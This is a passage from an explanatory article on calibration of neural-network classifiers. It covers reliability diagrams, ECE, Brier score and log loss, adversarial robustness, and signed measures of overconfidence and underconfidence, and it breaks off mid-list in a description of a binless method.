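# Underconfident and overconfident classifiers, and why calibration metrics penalise both

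## Confidence, accuracy and attacks on classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into types of animal and vehicle. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which give a probability with each answer. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts, and its accuracy is the share of its predictions that are correct. A classifier is calibrated if predictions made at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Calibration metrics penalise both overconfident classifiers, which are right less often than their confidence implies, and underconfident ones, which are right more often.

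Confidence matters because people and other software act on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that refers cases to a doctor when its confidence is low. If the network is overconfident, it fails to refer some cases it has misdiagnosed, and if it is underconfident, the doctor spends time rechecking cases it diagnosed correctly.

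### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With K classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

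The exponential makes every logit positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total about 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.67.

Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels, but multiplying the logits does. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 gives a confidence of 0.87, and halving them gives 0.51. The predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, is the same in all three cases. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every prediction and still report very different confidence.

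Softmax also sets a minimum confidence. The K probabilities sum to 1, so their average is 1/K, and the largest can't be smaller than the average. A ten-class classifier therefore can't report a confidence below 0.1, and a two-class classifier can't go below 0.5. If a ten-class classifier gets every input wrong, calibration would require a confidence of zero, which softmax can't produce, so the classifier is overconfident by at least 0.1.

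### What calibration means and how to see it

Guo and colleagues write the definition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Among all predictions that a calibrated classifier makes at confidence p, a share p is correct. If it makes 100 predictions at 0.8, it gets 80 right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) uses the same level to illustrate overconfidence and underconfidence. An assessor is overconfident if only 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.8 are true, and underconfident if 95% are true. A single prediction can't show whether a classifier is calibrated, since an event with a probability of 0.8 fails to happen one time in five.

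Some papers define overconfidence differently. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the mean confidence on wrong predictions alone. A classifier that always reports 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.8 for overconfidence on this definition because its confidence is also 0.8 when it is wrong. In what follows, overconfidence always means confidence above the share of correct predictions.

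Evaluators usually plot calibration in a reliability diagram. They group the predictions into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), then plot each bin's mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean underconfidence, and points below it mean overconfidence.

A reliability diagram can show that a classifier is underconfident at one confidence level and overconfident at another. Suppose 200 predictions fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, with a mean confidence of 0.65, and 160 of them are correct. The accuracy is 0.80, so the point is 0.15 above the diagonal and the classifier is underconfident there. The same classifier might have 500 predictions in the top bin, with a mean confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.92. That point is 0.05 below the diagonal, so the classifier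 is overconfident there.

A reliability diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from a dozen images. For that reason, they print a histogram of confidences above each diagram. The expected calibration error (ECE), the most common single-number summary, weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the predictions.

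Calibration began with weather forecasts. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to every weather prediction. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared the stated chances of rain in 85 forecasts with how often it rained, and concluded that the forecaster ought to adjust his scale. Psychologists later ran the same check on ordinary people, asking them, for instance, whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur and how sure they were. Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed that work and found weather forecasters quite well calibrated and most other people overconfident on most tasks. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) cites Murphy and Epstein (1967) and Dawid (1982) for the formal definition of calibration, and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983)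 for the reliability diagram.

Brier also saw that calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. In one of his examples, it rained on three days out of ten. A forecaster who said "30%" every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a classifier that always predicts the same one of ten equally common classes, with a confidence of 0.1, has zero calibration error but only 10% accuracy.

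### Clean inputs, attacked inputs and the limit between them

The test inputs so far have been clean, meaning that nobody has altered them. An attacked input is a clean input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier fail. In images, the change can be almost invisible to a person.

The perturbation limit, written ε, sets how much an attacker may change an image. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 steps. This is an ℓ∞ limit because it bounds the largest single change, whereas an ℓ2 limit bounds the overall size of the change. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. *RobustBench*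 (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the best-known public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, uses these ℓ∞ limits. Researchers chose limits at which the true label should stay the same, so a wrong answer on an attacked image is the classifier's mistake.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for a damaging change within the limit. The attacker usually has full access to the network, which the field calls a white-box setting. PGD needs a loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the true class. At each step the attack computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, and nudges every value in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. In symbols,

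$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where α is the step size, θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the true label, and Π is the pulling back. A number after the name, as in PGD-20, is the number of steps. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step and stops.

PGD can fail when a network puts a probability of almost exactly 1 on the true class. The gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD failed and the model's extreme confidence made it look robust. After they divided all the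 logits by a constant, which leaves every predicted class unchanged, PGD gave a much more accurate picture of how fragile the model was.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid failures like this. It runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- a second such version, with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the predicted class
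- Square Attack, a black-box attack, which only queries the model and never sees its gradients

AutoAttack doesn't need to be tuned for each new model, which was much of its purpose. In tests on more than 50 published classifiers, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test, and it is still used as one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses ten-step PGD to choose among versions of a model during training, and AutoAttack at the 8/255 limit for the final score.

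That score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the classifier gets right under every change within the limit. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so papers report the share that survived a particular attack. The reported figure is an upper bound, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed. It is close to meaningless unless the attack and the limit are named. The bound can be far above the true value. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues examined one model whose own paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, and rerunning Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered it to 7.4%.

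All of these attacks aim to change the predicted class. An attacker can also change the confidence and leave the class the same. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that lower confidence and attacks that raise it. If low-confidence inputs go to human reviewers, lowering confidence sends them many cases that didn't need review, while raising it gets doubtful inputs accepted without a check. Neither clean nor robust accuracy measures the effect of these attacks.

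### Training against the worst case

A defence is a training method or an added step meant to keep a classifier reliable on attacked inputs. The most studied one is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each example's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the limit:

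$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The set S holds the allowed changes δ. In practice, training alternates between using PGD to attack the current network, which produces altered training images, and updating the network's parameters to improve its performance on those images. This method also tends to lower the network's confidence on clean images, which strongly affects its calibration scores.

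In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried. Defences have improved since, but they lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the scores of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for the 8/255 perturbation limit. They average 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack, and the most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. Bunzel criticises papers for rarely reporting what the same network would have scored without the defence. He looked up those scores, using a closely related architecture where he found no exact match, and found that the defended models averaged 7.59 percentage points lower on clean images. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in his comparison scores 99.5%.

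### Four numbers that disagree

A careful paper on a defence may report accuracy and calibration error on both clean and attacked inputs. A model often does well on some of these measures and badly on others. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images, the undefended model had an ECE of 4%. The models defended against ℓ∞-bounded attacks averaged 21%, with one reaching 70%, and most of them were underconfident.

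The invented figures below show the pattern a reader might meet in full.

| | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean inputs | 95% | 87% |
| Accuracy, attacked inputs | 0% | 53% |
| Calibration error, clean inputs | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Calibration error, attacked inputs | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The defence lowers accuracy by eight points on clean inputs and raises it by 53 on attacked ones. Its calibration error is about five times higher on clean inputs and about twelve times lower on attacked ones. The calibration figures are unsigned, so the defended model's 0.21 could come from confidence that is too low on correct answers or far too high on wrong ones. That error may be a reason to reject the defended model, but it could matter less if a simple rescaling of the confidences would remove most of it.

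## Why calibration metrics penalise both errors

The calibration errors in that table are unsigned because the expected calibration error (ECE) takes the absolute value of every gap between confidence and accuracy. An evaluator computes it from the bins of a reliability diagram. Guo and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

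Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the bin's accuracy, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is its mean confidence.

The classifier described earlier was underconfident in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 and overconfident in the top bin. Suppose it made 300 more predictions, with a mean confidence of 0.85, and got 85% of them right. The calculation is then as follows.

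| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Absolute gap | Share of predictions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.055. More than half of it comes from the underconfident bin, which holds only a fifth of the predictions. If the evaluator kept the signs, the two contributions would nearly cancel.

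Other versions of the metric also treat overconfidence and underconfidence the same way. Nixon and colleagues recommend squaring the gaps, which gives large gaps more weight in either direction. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which in this case is the 0.15 gap from underconfidence.

Taking the absolute value of each bin's gap doesn't stop underconfidence and overconfidence from cancelling within a bin. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 0.82 and gets all of them right, then makes 100 at 0.88 and gets 70 right. All 200 land in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured gap is zero. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) defines calibration error without bins, as the expected absolute difference between a stated probability and the true frequency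 at exactly that probability. This definition prevents the cancellation, but it is usable mainly in theory, because almost every prediction on a real test set has its own confidence value and evaluators have to group them.

### Two wrong models under three metrics

If two models are each right 90% of the time, but one always outputs a confidence of 0.80 and the other always outputs 1.00, the first is underconfident and the second is overconfident. Each model's predictions all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10, so both models have an ECE of 0.10.

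The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the cautious model the difference is 0.2 on right predictions and 0.8 on wrong ones:

$$0.9 \times 0.2^2 + 0.1 \times 0.8^2 = 0.036 + 0.064 = 0.10$$

The certain model scores 0 on each right prediction and 1 on each wrong one, which also averages 0.10. A calibrated model, which assigns a probability of 0.90 to its predictions, scores 0.09. Lower is better, so the Brier score ranks the two miscalibrated models equal, slightly behind the calibrated one.

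Log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For the cautious model it is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.8 - 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.362$$

and for the calibrated model it is 0.325. The certain model gave a probability of zero to being wrong, and it was wrong one time in ten. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its log loss is infinite too. One such mistake in a million predictions would have had the same effect.

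Adding two models that stop just short of certainty shows how the metrics drift apart. All five are right 90% of the time.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.362 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0999 | 0.100 | 0.921 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.100 | infinite |

Published log losses are rarely infinite, because software often replaces a probability of zero with a tiny positive number, or floor, before taking the logarithm. The fully certain model's log loss would be about 1.6 with a floor of $10^{-7}$ and about 3.5 with a floor of $10^{-15}$, so the reported figure depends mostly on the choice of floor.

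These scores apply to a single yes-or-no event, whether the prediction was right. Papers on classifiers with many classes usually report versions that cover every class. Their log loss uses the probability given to the true class, and their Brier score often sums the squared differences over all classes. With two classes, the summed Brier score is twice the one used here. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same version.

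### Where the difference comes from

Suppose a prediction is right with true frequency q, and the model states p. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $q(1-q)$ doesn't depend on the predicted probability $p$. Even the calibrated model scores 0.09, because nobody can tell which one of its ten predictions will fail. Misstating the probability adds $(p-q)^2$, which can never be more than 1. Squaring removes the sign of the error, so the cautious model and the certain one both receive the same extra penalty of 0.01.

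For log loss, the excess over a calibrated model is

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so log loss penalises both underconfidence and overconfidence. But as p approaches 1, the $1-p$ in the last denominator approaches zero, and the excess grows without limit unless the model is always right.

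Underconfidence can add only a limited amount to a two-class model's log loss, because the model can't state less than 0.5 for the class it predicts. If it is right 90% of the time, stating 0.5 gives a log loss of 0.693, only 0.368 above the calibrated value. Smaller errors also have unequal effects. At a true frequency of 0.9, stating 0.99 adds 0.144 to the log loss, while stating 0.81, which is equally far off, adds 0.031. Overstating adds more to the log loss than understating by the same amount whenever a prediction is right more than half the time, and the reverse holds when it is right less than half the time.

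The gap between the log score and the Brier score can be large on real forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) compared five ways of predicting whether a language model would complete tasks on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Nearly half of the runs hit a step limit before finishing. When those runs were counted as failures instead of being excluded, the only predictor with a mean forecast above 0.5 became worse by 2.07 on the log score and by 0.12 on the Brier score.

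Log loss can get worse even as a classifier's accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its log loss on the same images rose as its probability estimates got worse.

### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other probability gives a worse expected score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the Brier score and log loss as the most popular strictly proper rules. They are strictly proper because both excess formulas equal zero when the stated probability matches the true one and are positive otherwise.

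The Brier score has to square the difference between probability and outcome, because the plain absolute difference would reward overconfidence. Under absolute differences, a model that is right 90% of the time would score an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for truthfully stating 0.90, but only 0.10 for stating 1.00, which makes the rule improper. ECE also uses absolute differences but avoids the problem, because it averages the outcomes in a bin before comparing them with the confidence.

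Accuracy is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. In a two-class problem, it depends only on which side of 0.5 the predicted probability falls, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 score the same.

ECE is computed over groups of predictions, so it isn't a scoring rule in this sense, and truthful probabilities aren't the only way to bring it to zero. Suppose a model is always right on half of its inputs and right 80% of the time on the other half. Its ECE is zero if its confidence is 1.00 on the first half and 0.80 on the second, but also if its confidence is 0.90 on every input. The Brier score is 0.08 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Raghu and colleagues raise this objection to a version of ECE for multi-step tasks, because it gives a perfect score to any forecast that is right on average within every bin.

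Nixon and colleagues observe that networks trained with a proper score are often miscalibrated. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, the training loss keeps falling as confidence rises towards 100%, which is close to the network's accuracy on those examples. The network is right less often on new inputs, so its confidence there is too high.

Proper scores are also uncommon in published evaluations. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy appeared in more than half of the relevant papers at two of the conferences, while the Brier score and log loss each appeared in fewer than 15%.

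### Whether underconfidence is the safe error

Some researchers think a metric shouldn't treat the two errors alike. In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that decides whether it is safe for an aircraft to land. Overconfidence in the wrong answer could kill people, so the researchers would rather have a model that is unsure of the right answer. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) makes a similar argument for safety-critical uses in general.

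Two metrics build in this preference. *On Mixup Training* (2019) introduces the overconfidence error, which works like ECE but counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and multiplies each bin's gap by its confidence. This error is 0.10 for the certain model and zero for the cautious one. Sumler and colleagues propose a metric that takes a model's actual log loss and subtracts the log loss expected if its probabilities were true. A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The cautious model scores −0.14 and the certain model scores infinity.

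A useless model can score well on both metrics. A two-class classifier that is always right and always gives a confidence of 0.51 has an overconfidence error of zero. One that gives 0.50 for every input scores zero on Sumler and colleagues' metric, whether it is right half the time or always. Sumler and colleagues accept this, and advise reading a score near zero as "safe" calibration rather than perfect calibration. They also concede that underconfident algorithms are over-cautious and statistically inefficient.

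That inefficiency raises costs. Suppose, for example, that a mistake costs 100, a human review costs 15, and the reviewer catches every mistake. Accepting a prediction that is right with probability p costs 100 × (1 − p) on average, so review is cheaper when p is below 0.85.

| | True frequency | Stated confidence | Decision | Expected cost | Cost of the better decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
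| Underconfident | 0.90 | 0.80 | review | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Overconfident | 0.80 | 0.90 | accept | 20 | 15 | 5 |

Underconfidence sends one prediction to a reviewer unnecessarily, and overconfidence keeps the other from getting a review it needed. Each error loses 5, even though a misclassification costs more than six times as much as a review.

The losses are equal here because both true frequencies are 0.05 from the threshold. The objection is right that the worst cases differ greatly. A needless review can waste at most 15, while accepting a prediction that is certain to be wrong wastes 85. But classifiers make many predictions, and 17 needless reviews that waste 5 each also waste 85 in total.

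Ao and colleagues likewise point out that when a system sends low-confidence cases to human experts, an underconfident model gives the experts more correct predictions to check. If the experts can review only a fixed number of cases, these unnecessary checks delay or displace reviews of doubtful predictions, so mistakes can get through.

### From one threshold to all of them

The Brier score and log loss extend the review example to every possible ratio of costs. Let c be the confidence below which review is worth its cost. A misstated probability changes the decision only if c lies between the stated value p and the true value q. The expected loss is then |q − c| times the cost of a mistake, which in the example is 0.05 × 100 whether p is too high or too low. A weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives a proper score. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary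 Experiments* (2009) traces this construction to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

The two scores differ because they weight thresholds differently. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the Brier score a weight of 2 at every threshold and log loss a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). The log-loss weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, and its total over all thresholds is infinite. A model that states 1.00 skips the review at every threshold, including those where a mistake costs thousands of times as much as a review. Log loss weights those thresholds very heavily, while the Brier score weights them the same as any other.

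Unequal costs should enter through the decision threshold. Flores and colleagues state the standard result that, for a calibrated model, the best decision threshold equals the cost ratio. In the review example, the threshold of 0.85 already accounts for the high cost of a mistake. If a mistake cost 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 0.985 and the probabilities would not need to change. Lowering a model's confidence to be safe counts the cost twice, once in the probability and again in the threshold. A user could compensate by lowering the threshold, but would need to know the size of the bias, and could then correct the probabilities instead.

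An evaluator who cares more about some decisions than others can weight the score accordingly without rewarding false probabilities. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024), written for medical risk models, weights the thresholds unevenly and keeps the score proper. Flores and colleagues average only over the plausible range of cost ratios, since few clinicians would treat a patient at every threshold from 0 to 1. Raghu and colleagues use a version whose weight peaks at a threshold of 0.25. Under their score, as under the ordinary Brier score, a model still does best by stating the true probability. The overconfidence error lacks this property, because a model can reduce it to zero by understating its confidence in every prediction.

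### What miscalibrated confidence does to users

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested both errors on people in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 participants to say which of three cities a photograph showed. Each participant answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

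| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

The underconfident AI hurt its users' performance about as much as the overconfident one did. Participants rejected good advice from the underconfident AI and followed bad advice from the overconfident one, and fewer than 30% in either group noticed that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated. This is evidence against the idea that caution is harmless, but it doesn't settle what happens when one kind of mistake is far worse, because every wrong answer counted the same in this task.

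In a second experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants about the AI's miscalibration and gave them feedback on its answers. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Their results didn't improve, because they also lost trust in the AI's predictions and ignored more of its correct advice. So warning people that a model tends to understate its confidence may not be enough to improve their results.

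Designers may be able to correct for users who read too much into a model's confidence without understating that confidence across the board. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers when they see the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates became more accurate when the explanations were worded to match the model's own confidence, with doubtful language used only for the answers it was unsure of.

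### Where a cautious bias is still defended

The reply that the decision threshold should account for the consequences of errors depends on someone setting a threshold and on the probabilities staying as accurate as they were in testing, neither of which always happens.

Sumler and colleagues take their metric from target tracking, where no one reviews individual estimates. A tracking program combines its previous estimate of an object's position with each new measurement, weighting each by its certainty. An overconfident tracker gives too much weight to its previous estimate, so it can drift further and further from the object. An underconfident tracker follows the measurements too closely, which makes its estimates noisier, but it can still recover. Overconfidence is worse here because it keeps the tracker from correcting later errors, and no choice of threshold would fix that.

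A guardrail is a classifier that labels a language model's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained one on the same safety cases in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. Their training loss compares the guardrail's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions. The loss penalises a gap in either direction, but more heavily when the confidence is too high. They argue that a confident mistake on an unfamiliar format does more harm than excess caution, which a human reviewer can deal with. They also warn that underconfident correct decisions send too many cases to human review.

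The guardrail's average ECE on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats was about 8 points, compared with 30 when Pham and colleagues removed the calibration penalty. With the penalty, the guardrail accepted 73% to 78% of cases without review, compared with 34% to 42% without it, although the version without the penalty was more accurate on the few cases it accepted. Because Pham and colleagues removed the whole penalty, we can't tell from these comparisons how much the extra weight on overconfidence contributed. The results give little support for deliberate underconfidence, since the penalty as a whole improved calibration and reduced reviewers' work.

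Very high stakes make calibration hard to check. If a mistake costs 10,000 times as much as a review, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 0.9999. To tell whether predictions stated at that level are right that often, an evaluator would need tens of thousands of test cases, more than most test sets contain. Rounding such a confidence down is reasonable because the evidence can't support it, and the extra reviews cost little compared with the mistake they might prevent. This reasoning doesn't justify stating 0.80 on ordinary inputs when the model is right 90% of the time, since a few hundred labelled examples are enough to reveal the gap.

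## Finding the direction of the error and its limits

An evaluator who finds a gap between confidence and accuracy also needs to know its direction, because overconfidence and underconfidence need opposite corrections. The usual correction divides the model's logits by a number called the temperature. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recommends raising the temperature for an overconfident model, which lowers its confidence, and lowering the temperature for an underconfident one. Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute value of each gap, so it can't show which correction to make.

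### Mean confidence minus accuracy

The quickest check is the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. It needs no bins, and readers can calculate it from any paper that reports both numbers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) took the measure from psychology and applied it to 11 language models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' mean confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, a signed gap of +0.09.

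A classifier's error can run in the opposite direction from what its documentation suggests. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested Laya, a published decision model whose documentation seems to warn of overconfidence. Laya's mean confidence was 0.553 and its accuracy was 0.767, so it was underconfident, with a signed gap of −0.214. Its default settings already lowered its confidence by dividing its logits by temperatures between 1.25 and 1.98. A user who relied on the documentation and raised the temperature further would have widened the gap.

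Papers also differ in the order of subtraction. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) subtracts confidence from the outcome, so a negative number there means overconfidence.

The signed gap is more informative next to the ECE. Its size can never exceed the ECE, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. Every one of Laya's bins was underconfident, and its ECE was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 bins of equal width, and again with bins holding equal numbers of predictions. If the ECE is larger than the signed gap, some bins are overconfident and others underconfident. Let O be the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident bins and U the part from underconfident ones. Then the ECE is O + U and the signed gap is O − U, which gives

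$$O = \frac{\text{ECE} + \text{gap}}{2}, \qquad U = \frac{\text{ECE} - \text{gap}}{2}$$

The three-bin classifier in the previous section had an ECE of 0.055 and a signed gap of −0.005. Overconfidence therefore contributed 0.025 and underconfidence 0.030.

### The miscalibration score

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, removed the absolute value from the ECE formula and called the result the miscalibration score:

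$$\text{MCS} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left( \text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m) \right)$$

Over a whole test set, this score equals the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy, whichever bins are used. Weighting each bin's mean confidence by its share of the predictions and adding up the results gives the overall mean confidence, and the same calculation for accuracy gives the overall accuracy. The score adds information when an evaluator computes it separately for each class, as Ao and colleagues did, because a model can be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another.

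They then combined the class scores into one number. They added up the scores of the overconfident classes, weighted by class size, and multiplied the total by the share of classes that were overconfident. They did the same for the underconfident classes and added the two results. By this measure, nine of 13 ImageNet models were underconfident, including most of the vision transformers, a newer design of image network. All nine models they tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet were overconfident.

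Multiplying each group's contribution by its share of the classes can reverse the sign of the total. Suppose a fifth of the classes are overconfident and together contribute +0.03 to the signed gap, while the rest are underconfident and contribute −0.02. The signed gap is +0.01, but the combined score is 0.2 × 0.03 − 0.8 × 0.02 = −0.01.

Ao and colleagues also grouped inputs by their true class, which can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. For example, a classifier might answer "cat" with a confidence of 0.70 for each of 100 blurred photographs, 70 of cats and 30 of dogs. It is calibrated, since 70 answers are right. But grouping by true class gives a gap of −0.30 on the cats, where every answer is right, and +0.70 on the dogs, where every answer is wrong. Grouping by the predicted class avoids this problem.

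### How a signed score can mislead

A signed gap of zero doesn't mean a model is calibrated. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.60 to half its inputs and 0.95 to the other half.

| Inputs | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second half | 0.95 | 0.75 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0 | 0.20 (ECE) |

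The signed gap is 0 and the ECE is 0.20, with overconfidence and underconfidence contributing 0.10 each. A user who sent the low-confidence half for review would be checking the answers that were more often right. Changing the temperature wouldn't help much, because it moves both confidences in the same direction.

Milder versions occur in practice. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports an overall gap of +0.027, which is small enough to ignore but is the sum of positive and negative contributions as large as +0.057. In one group of 270 items, the model gave 240 a confidence above 0.8. Its mean confidence on those 240 was 0.23 above its accuracy, so accepting only its most confident answers would not have avoided the error.

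Errors can also cancel among inputs that share the same confidence. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* describes models that are overconfident in one region of the input space and underconfident in another, so that they look calibrated even on a reliability diagram. Finer confidence bins can't separate these inputs, so the evaluator has to compare calibration across kinds of input, such as photographs from different cameras.

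### Splitting the error without bins

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, define the two parts of the calibration error without bins. If c is a prediction's confidence and q is the true frequency of being right at that confidence, then

$$\text{over} = \mathbb{E}[\max(c - q, 0)], \qquad \text{under} = \mathbb{E}[\max(q - c, 0)]$$

The parts add up to the calibration error, and their difference is the signed gap. The difficulty is that nobody observes q. The V-ECE procedure estimates its position relative to c as follows:

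1. Divide the test data into five parts and set one aside.
2. On the other four, fit a recalibrator, a small model that takes the classifier's probabilities and predicts corrected ones.
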